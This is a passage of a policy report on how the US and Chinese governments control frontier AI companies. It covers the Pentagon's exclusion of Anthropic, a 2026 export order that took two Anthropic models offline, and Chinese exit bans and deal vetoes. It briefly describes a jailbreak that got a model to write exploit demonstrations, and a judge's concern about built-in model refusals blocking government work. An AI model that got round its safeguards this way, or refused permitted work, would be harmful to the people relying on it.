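Both laws let the defense secretary exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", and both list sabotage first when defining that risk. Section 3252, the law before Lin, covers what "an adversary" may do to a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law before the D.C. Circuit, covers what "any person" may do, including manipulating a product as well as sabotaging it. A company that is uncooperative but not hostile therefore fits the second definition more easily. Before 2026, the only publicly known use of either law was a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

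The two courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott along with the designation. The government's lawyers admitted that no statute authorized the boycott. She concluded from the breadth of the measures, and from the insults that came with them, that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, in violation of the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks much more like an ordinary purchasing decision. Its majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

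The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin found that Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted, that the wrong official had written the risk assessment, and that nobody had seriously considered milder measures. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

For other AI companies, the most important disagreement between Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority is about what the danger was. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models and found none. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, was more worried about the refusals built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained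 models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Lin had treated one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as minor because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

Katsas's worry is more realistic than the remote shutdown in Michael's memo, but it applies to every company that trains its models to refuse anything, which all the leading American ones do. Anthropic similarly argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

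Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition in the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that she argued Anthropic did fall within that definition. The summary almost certainly should read "did not", since a judge who thought Anthropic met the definition would have had little reason to disagree with the majority on that point.

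### What the government obtained

Unless the full D.C. Circuit decides otherwise, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. One valid designation is enough, so Lin's ruling against the other does not lift the ban. Her ruling does protect Anthropic's business with other agencies and its private business with defense contractors. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

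Excluding Anthropic gave the government a narrow veto over use, but not direction of the model. Anthropic kept its two limits, nobody retrained Claude, and Hegseth did not use Title I. The Pentagon and its contractors did have custody of the copies already on their networks, and US forces reportedly used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban. But those copies do not improve, and they lose value each time a better model appears. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its next model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

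Hegseth could risk banning Anthropic because, as he told Amodei, he had many other suppliers. If one company had a decisive lead, no other supplier could match it, and banning it would leave the military using the second-best system while the company kept the best one.

The boycott would have been far more dangerous to Anthropic than the designation. Amazon and Google are both large Pentagon contractors, and they rent Anthropic the computers it runs on. If they had fully complied with Hegseth's post, Anthropic would have lost the compute it needs to serve its customers or train new models. That would have given the government a veto over the company's future, and a company under that threat might well have agreed to let the government direct its models. Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott, but Congress could grant it. In 2018 it passed a law barring federal agencies from contracting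 with companies that relied on equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei.

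## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models and government control without ownership

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models three days after their release. The department did not take any of the company's shares, model weights or computers. It used export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. It lifted the order after 18 days.

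### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on June 9. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, so they could find software flaws before attackers did.

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic over an earlier version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use it. Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut the firm off quickly when the government asked.

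The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and rents it computers. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that all the leading models worried him, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

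According to Anthropic, the government told it at 1 p.m. the next day to take both models down within 90 minutes. The company did not do so. A Commerce Department letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had required a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use the two models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but not Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and a violation could bring criminal penalties. So it cut off everyone, as it explained that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while evaluating the two models.

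Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", and Fable stayed offline. He withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

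### How a letter can work as an export ban

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, usually through published rules, which take time to write. It can act much faster by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a license for a certain kind of transaction. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

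The order could reach people inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a company shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, that legally counts as an export to Canada.

Both tools are well established, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to a model that people use over the internet. The user sends a prompt, computers that Anthropic rents run the model and return an answer, and the weights never leave the data center.

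Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that no export takes place. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Members of the House seem to have read the law the same way. In January they passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), which they would hardly have needed if the law already covered it.

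The government could answer that access gives the technology away gradually. In distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export.

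Rozenshtein raises a more promising argument for the government, that some of the answers could themselves be controlled technology. An answer containing what someone needed to build a cyberweapon might qualify, and Anthropic does release its models' answers to users. But this argument would justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify blocking all of them, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest.

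The order's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because showing someone the weights probably is a release. Applying the order to these employees could also do the most damage to its purpose, because some of them might have been the people best able to repair the safeguards.

Lutnick's choice of regulation was also odd. The one he cited covers military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied his order to citizens of every foreign country. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him for evidence of any such use. They also asked whether he had followed the notice procedure that the 2018 act requires for new controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

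No court answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds software for lawyers, sued on June 23 because its developers included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped it once the models were back, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit would have been hard to win, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the main statute under which courts review agency actions. Legion would have had to show that Lutnick had gone beyond the act or violated the Constitution.

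### Two accounts of the danger

Administration officials say Anthropic ignored a serious warning. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Another official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway.

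Anthropic says it had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. It says the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. In one case Fable also wrote a demonstration of how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

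Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. Much of it comes from the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. Officials did not publish their evidence during the first weeks. The two accounts of whether Anthropic refused to act are closer than they sound. The company disputed the danger and kept both models running until the letter came, and an official who wanted quick action could fairly call that a refusal.

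Another disagreement was over what the government should measure. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools, or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defense, that weaker models could do the same, matters only under the first approach. Hoefer thinks officials will drift toward the second because it is easier to administer, as it doesn't require tracking what every other model can do.

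A company with a decisive lead would lose this defense under either approach, because no other model could do what its best one did. A government could justify controlling that company more easily than any other, though it might also be the hardest to control in practice.

### Amazon as an informant

The information that led to the June order came from another company, Amazon, which was Anthropic's investor, its cloud provider and a user of its models. Amazon learned about the jailbreak as a user, by testing a product that was already on sale.

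A cloud provider can also see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, so it might notice a very large training run before any product existed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. A similar rule for domestic customers would help the government detect large training runs by an AI company that kept its best system for internal use, as the imaginary Larkfield could. The provider would still not know how good the model was.

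Informants have their own interests. Amazon sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, but it also stood to lose money if its investment in Anthropic did badly. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. An official who hears from a developer's rival that a model is dangerous needs staff who can check the claim, and on June 12 the government allowed about a day for that.

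### The June executive order and what followed

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that suggested a gentler approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, told officials to design a voluntary early-access scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. A company can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

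The order also states that its section on advanced models does not authorize mandatory licensing. Lutnick's action was legally consistent with that promise because he used a power he already had under the 2018 act, and the order left existing powers in place. But the letter made the scheme look less voluntary. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios that weekend. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

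The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also already worked with Anthropic on pre-release tests for nearly two years, and on May 5 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Officials learn from testing what a model can do, but as Hoefer notes, no published standard connects a result to a consequence, so a company cannot tell in advance which finding would keep its model off the market.

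The White House presented the finished scheme to the leading companies on August 4 and did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, learned some of the terms from people who knew them. The scheme apparently covers only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and their own employees would reportedly have limited access to it while the government reviews it.

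If that last report is right, the term it describes matters most for who would control a lead, because it would briefly restrict what a company does with its best model in private. The June 12 order restricted private use much less. It barred Anthropic's foreign staff but let American employees keep using both models for research, and a ban based on nationality would not cover AI systems doing research inside an American data center. Even the August scheme depends on the company choosing to submit its model.

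The scheme was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration agreed in September to settle a public-records lawsuit with a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, but later refused to give it key documents. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the NSA's double role, since the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, want to move oversight to a civilian agency.

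Allied governments, meanwhile, may have lost influence. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models.

### The soft nationalization thesis

Deric Cheng and colleagues at the research group Convergence Analysis predicted something like this in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They expected the US government to gain control through many separate policies. The events of 2026 support some of their premises better than others.

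It assumes that more capable AI will raise national security concerns, and that these will push the government to act whatever its general views on regulation. The evidence for this is strong. The Trump administration revoked its predecessor's reporting rules for AI companies on taking office and promised to leave the industry alone, but it changed course within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do to software.

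Cheng and colleagues also hold that full nationalization is unlikely, because it would be legally difficult, politically unpopular and hard to carry out in an industry with so much private investment. Nobody tried it in 2026. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the government needed only a letter to get the two models taken offline. But this is weak evidence of what a president would do if a decisive lead were at stake. None was at stake in June, because other companies had comparable models or soon would.

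Another premise is that the government has many ways to influence a company without owning it and can combine them. Anthropic faced four of them in five months: a purchasing ban, a threat under the Defense Production Act, an export order and an early-access scheme. But these did not form a coherent plan. The Pentagon was excluding Anthropic as a security risk while the NSA, one of its own agencies, used the company's model. Gradual control might require more coordination than the government has shown.

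The next claim, escalation, is that officials will use stronger measures as their concerns grow. The record is mixed. The export order was much stronger than anything before it, but it lasted only 18 days, and the early-access period shrank from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the order. But Anthropic did not return to its June 11 position. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), it promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if it broke those promises. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses more harmless requests. Because the company changed its product to get the veto lifted, the government's veto also let it direct the company to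 a small degree.

Finally, the thesis requires that these measures be enough, so that the government would turn to ownership only as a last resort. This is its weakest premise in the case of a decisive lead. The measures that worked in 2026 all affected things an AI company wants from outside, such as customers, contracts and foreign staff. A company whose AI systems did most of its research could give up all of these for a few months and keep extending its lead.

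A skeptic could also object to the term "soft nationalization." The Food and Drug Administration can keep any new medicine off the American market, but people don't say it has softly nationalized the drug industry. If every new rule counts as nationalization, the thesis can hardly be wrong. The thesis is more interesting if it predicts that the state will come to direct which models companies train and what people use them for. So far, the only clear example of that is Anthropic's filter.

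### Government shares in AI companies

The government could also buy shares in AI companies. In June 2026 Trump talked about the public owning part of them, and OpenAI reportedly offered a 5 percent stake. Both were still proposals in early December.

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, 5 percent of the company would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for every person in the United States. For some years the government could profit from the stake only by selling it, because directors decide whether to pay dividends, and companies that lose money rarely pay them. The stake could become worth far more if OpenAI gained a decisive lead, which is the main attraction for anyone who wants the public to share in the gains.

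Owning shares does not automatically give a government inside information about a company, though large investors often negotiate for regular reports or a seat at board meetings. The US government got neither when it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It took a passive stake and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Even a shareholder with good access normally learns about revenue and strategy, not a model's latest test results.

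A 5 percent stake would give the government even less power to direct a company. Five percent of the votes cannot win a shareholder election on its own, and OpenAI's shareholders do not elect its directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has appointed them since the company's restructuring in October 2025. Even with ten times as many ordinary shares, the government could still be unable to replace the chief executive.

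A stake in OpenAI might even make the government slower to use its existing powers. If blocking a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Treasury would lose about $4 billion on paper, while blocking a rival's release might make it money. The sum is small relative to the federal budget, but Anthropic's lawyers would certainly cite the government's financial interest in court.

Officials who want control can ask for it separately. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government received a single "golden share". The share has almost no financial value, but it lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let the president block large training runs or the internal use of new models, which would be more useful to a president worried about a decisive lead than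 5 percent of the profits.

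## How the Chinese party-state controls DeepSeek, Manus and other AI companies

If a Chinese company built the world's most capable AI system, the Chinese government would face fewer legal obstacles to taking control than the US government would in the same position. The Chinese Communist Party directs the government, the courts and the military, an arrangement that writers on China call the party-state. The party-state has repeatedly intervened in large technology companies since 2020, but has usually left them privately owned.

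### Ant Group's halted share sale

Ant Group, a payments and lending company controlled by the billionaire Jack Ma, planned to start trading on the Shanghai and Hong Kong stock exchanges on November 5, 2020. It expected to raise about $34 billion, a world record. In a speech in Shanghai on October 24, Ma accused regulators of stifling innovation and compared China's banks to pawnshops. Four financial regulators summoned him on November 2. The same day, officials published draft rules that would require online lenders to provide at least 30 percent of the money for joint loans with banks. Ant was providing about 2 percent of the money for its joint loans.

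The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale on November 3, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong listing too. The exchange acted under a rule that allows a halt when a major event means a company may no longer qualify to list. Xi Jinping, the party's leader, reportedly made the decision himself. Regulators later told Ant to reorganize under the central bank's supervision and in July 2023 fined it about $1 billion. Ma had given up control that January, when his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent.

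The state used a veto over a share sale to gain a good deal of power to direct Ant, which stayed private. How much the speech mattered is still disputed, because Ant's lending put risk on the banks and gave regulators reason to act anyway. The state blocked the sale ten days after the speech, but the reorganization took years. The veto worked because Ant needed permission to sell shares, and a company with a decisive lead might not need to raise money at all.

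### Travel limits at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model anyone could download that came close to the best American ones. The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported in March 2025 that company executives had restricted foreign travel for some research staff. It also reported that the government of Zhejiang Province, which includes Hangzhou, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders.

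Nobody has published a legal basis for either measure. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the travel limits. By May 2026, top researchers at other private companies were also handing their passports to their employers, on the grounds that they might know state or commercial secrets. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes this as sometimes company policy and sometimes government guidance, with little practical difference between the two.

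In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed official approval for even a short trip abroad, according to a Taiwanese summary, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). It is unclear whether the rule applies to every restricted executive's family.

The state has become a part-owner of DeepSeek, though apparently a minor one. DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) at a valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan himself and kept control, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. On those figures, the outside investors got only 7 or 8 percent of the company. A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors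 included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found that registration records list two state-owned phone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among DeepSeek's new investors. They invested alongside private firms through a partnership, and the manager of such a partnership usually casts the votes. But both companies answer to the state and run large data centers. If DeepSeek rented computers from them, they could learn about its training runs, much as Amazon could learn about Anthropic's.

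### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company started in China in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it on December 29 for about $2 billion.

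China's commerce ministry said in January that it would look into Meta's acquisition of Manus. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that on April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's top planning agency, prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement that did not name Meta.

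The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for national security under measures in force since 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, believes it is the first publicly reported use of those measures to prohibit a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI. The NDRC gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, which suggests that officials were concerned with the Chinese business behind the Singapore company. The parties had little chance of overturning the order in court, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. In the US, by contrast, Anthropic was able to challenge the Pentagon's designation in court within days.

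Meta complied, although the deal had apparently already closed. It cut Manus off from its data systems in June while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). By September the founders were running Manus independently again. Its ownership was still unsettled, and there was talk that the Chinese technology company Tencent might become the largest shareholder, according to *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026).

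Beijing used a veto over who could own Manus, and the founders, not the state, regained direction of the company. Officials did not need to hold anything in Singapore to do this, because they had the founders in China and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Beijing would have less leverage over a team that had already left China with its families and whose buyer did no business there.

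### What each instrument controls

A private company in China with at least three party members is supposed to have a party organization, and the Company Law requires the company to support that organization's activities. The party committee takes part in major decisions at state-owned firms, but at private firms it has no vote on the board, and its formal job is to see that the company follows the law and party policy. It gives the party information and a way to pass on its wishes. How much this helps the party direct the company depends on the people involved, since a committee led by a senior executive can get things done that an outside official could not.

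A "golden share" in China is usually a stake of about 1 percent that comes with a seat on the board. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and trains large AI models. The buyer appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, who reportedly has a say over content. One director can't outvote two, so a veto would require special rights in the company's charter. The director can still see board papers, which would help officials learn what a company was building.

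The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep what they learn of it secret. An agency could cite the law to demand a copy of a model's weights, which would give the state custody of them, or to demand engineers' help in running the model. The law also requires agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights, and lawyers disagree about how much it adds to older duties to assist the police. No public record shows an agency using the law to obtain an AI company's weights, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the company would have to keep the demand secret.

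Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow rules that took effect in August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Inspectors can ask about training data and how the algorithms work. This gives the regulator a veto over public release and some control over what models say about politics. But the rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so internal use could escape the regulator's oversight, as it could escape the ministry's in the Larkfield example.

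Other rules cover what companies do with users' data. In September 2026 the regulator was reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, according to the Ukrainian news account *Побоюються витоку технологій* (InternetUA, 2026). If the report is right, two of China's best-known AI companies may have been doing something important without officials' knowledge.

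Beijing is also moving to give itself a veto over AI exports. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but the controls would cover transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad. The US order against Anthropic in June did nearly the opposite, cutting off use over the internet but leaving the weights where they were.

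Days after the proposal, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and the company MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. It added that AI companies could continue commercial work "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). So the controls have not yet kept DeepSeek's weights in China. They would matter much more if DeepSeek pulled far ahead. Publishing the weights of its best model would then give every rival a copy, so the state would have a strong reason to forbid it.

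Exit bans can stop people from taking abroad know-how that export controls on files can't catch. China's exit and entry law already let the central government bar citizens from leaving on national security grounds. A more specific regulation, in force since September 15, 2026, lets the commerce ministry and other departments impose an exit ban on a citizen who breaks export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The regulation sets no maximum length for such a ban, and officials don't have to tell the person about it if doing so could affect national security.

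In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), the Japanese trade-security body CISTEC connects this article to the Manus founders and interprets it as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a specific violation. The text is narrower. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say that the article requires an actual violation and that officials may not restrict people just because of their job or employer. They also distinguish a formal ban, which border officers enforce, from an employer holding travel documents.

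The reported restrictions on AI researchers go well beyond this article, since they apply to people nobody has accused of breaking a rule. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that studied the regulation, had found no reported use of the new power by November 6. At least in this area, China's statutes are a poor guide to what officials do.

The state can also influence AI companies through compute and contracts. It owns the phone companies that run many of the data centers, local governments subsidize computing time, and state-owned firms are large customers. The Cairo Review notes that the current five-year plan mentions government purchases of computing services and a national system for monitoring and allocating them. If a company depended on this computing power, the state could block its training runs or tell it what to train as a condition of access. A company with its own chips would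 be freer. DeepSeek's parent, an investment fund, bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the state took much interest in it.

### Steering instead of seizure

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to nationalize its AI companies, because it can already steer them and seizing them would add little except responsibility for running them. A US president would need a statute that survives in court, whereas Chinese officials can make a request, and companies know that officials have many ways to punish a refusal.

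The state did not take over the company in any of the three cases, but it got most of what it apparently wanted in all of them. Officials also steer investment without formal orders. In April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies told companies including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American investment unless they had clearance first, The Next Web reported.

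But the three cases mostly involved vetoes, over a share sale, foreign travel and a foreign buyer. Directing a company's research is harder than blocking its plans, and the best-known attempt went badly. After R1's success, officials reportedly urged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Training reportedly kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, which delayed the model.

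State steering can also drive away the researchers a company needs. The Cairo Review argues that a company that answered mainly to bureaucrats could lose its best researchers and fall behind, however much state computing power it had. Exit bans keep today's senior staff in China but give younger researchers a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict. After the Manus order, Duncan Clark, a consultant and early adviser to Alibaba, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Some will decide to start elsewhere. Beijing is trying to make that harder too. Since July 2026, a new regulation has put outbound investment under what Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* calls full-process supervision.

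The steering argument also assumes that officials know what a company has built. DeepSeek got far with little state support, and the reported restrictions came after R1 had made it world-famous. Officials had noticed the company a little earlier, since China's premier invited Liang to a meeting on the day R1 came out, but that doesn't show they could judge an unreleased model. If DeepSeek's systems began doing most of its research, Liang and his staff would probably understand what that meant weeks or months before any ministry did.

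### Ministries, provinces and the military

Several state bodies would have a claim to control over a Chinese AI lead. The internet regulator approves public models, the commerce ministry controls technology exports, and the National Development and Reform Commission reviews foreign investment and plans data centers. The industry ministry wants factories to adopt AI quickly. The military reports to a separate commission that Xi chairs, so civilian ministries cannot give it orders.

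Chinese government bodies would want different things from a very capable model. A ministry in charge of economic growth would want companies across the country to use it, while the security services would want to keep it secret. Provinces also compete with each other, and in July 2025 Xi publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A provincial government with the leading company in its territory would want to protect local jobs and tax revenue, so it might be slow to hand the company over to Beijing.

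There is little evidence, though, of state bodies fighting over a particular AI company. In the Manus case the commerce ministry announced an inquiry and the NDRC issued the order, but the two jointly lead the review office, so this was probably ordinary cooperation. Zhejiang's screening of DeepSeek's investors also fits with what Beijing wanted. Xi can settle a dispute between ministries once it reaches him, but in a fast takeoff the ministries might each wait for his decision, or give the company conflicting instructions, while the company kept directing the system.

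### Military ties

The Chinese military uses Chinese AI models. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. This does not show that DeepSeek helped, because anyone can download its models. Chinese military researchers have also built a tool on Meta's downloadable Llama model, which is not evidence that Meta works for the Chinese military.

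Whether the companies actively cooperate is disputed. In June 2025 a US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. The official did not publish the evidence that this support was willing, and a procurement record may only show that a military unit wanted a contractor to install a free model. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to another company, Zhipu, alleging that it had aided military modernization. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

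The Cairo Review goes further in the companies' defense, saying there is no evidence that Chinese AI companies have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, and contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. That is a fair description of the public record, but the comparison is uneven because American companies announce defense contracts and argue about them in court, while a Chinese company could be punished for revealing secret work. Chinese companies' ties to the military may be deeper than outsiders can see, though the downloads alone don't prove it.

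### What would change in a crisis

The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the Chinese state to requisition privately owned facilities and equipment in an emergency, with compensation for losses, once the national legislature's standing committee has decided on mobilization and the president has ordered it. A data center would qualify much more clearly under this law than under the American statutes that Truman's lawyers considered. China has never declared a national mobilization under the law, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work for an AI company.

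The Cairo Review lists conditions that might push Beijing toward harder measures, including a military crisis over Taiwan, a company becoming indispensable while resisting guidance, an American company crossing a dangerous threshold first, and Chinese companies using chips overseas in ways Beijing could not control. Even then, it expects officials to start with tighter licensing, mandatory access and direct instructions, and to expropriate a company only if these failed. Merging the companies into one national project, as in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, would be a much larger step than anything on record.

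That gradual sequence seems plausible for a crisis lasting months. In a shorter one, officials could stop a company's staff from leaving the country and put security officers in its data centers within a day, without first winning a court case. They would have custody of the system almost at once, but directing it would take longer, because they would still need Liang or someone like him to explain what it could do and how to train the next one.

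Beijing tolerates independent AI companies largely because it needs their researchers to stay and be motivated. That reason would also weaken as AI systems took over research. If the leading system could do most of those researchers' work, the state would lose much less by seizing the company and would have more to gain from doing it quickly.

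## OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and who commands inside an AI company

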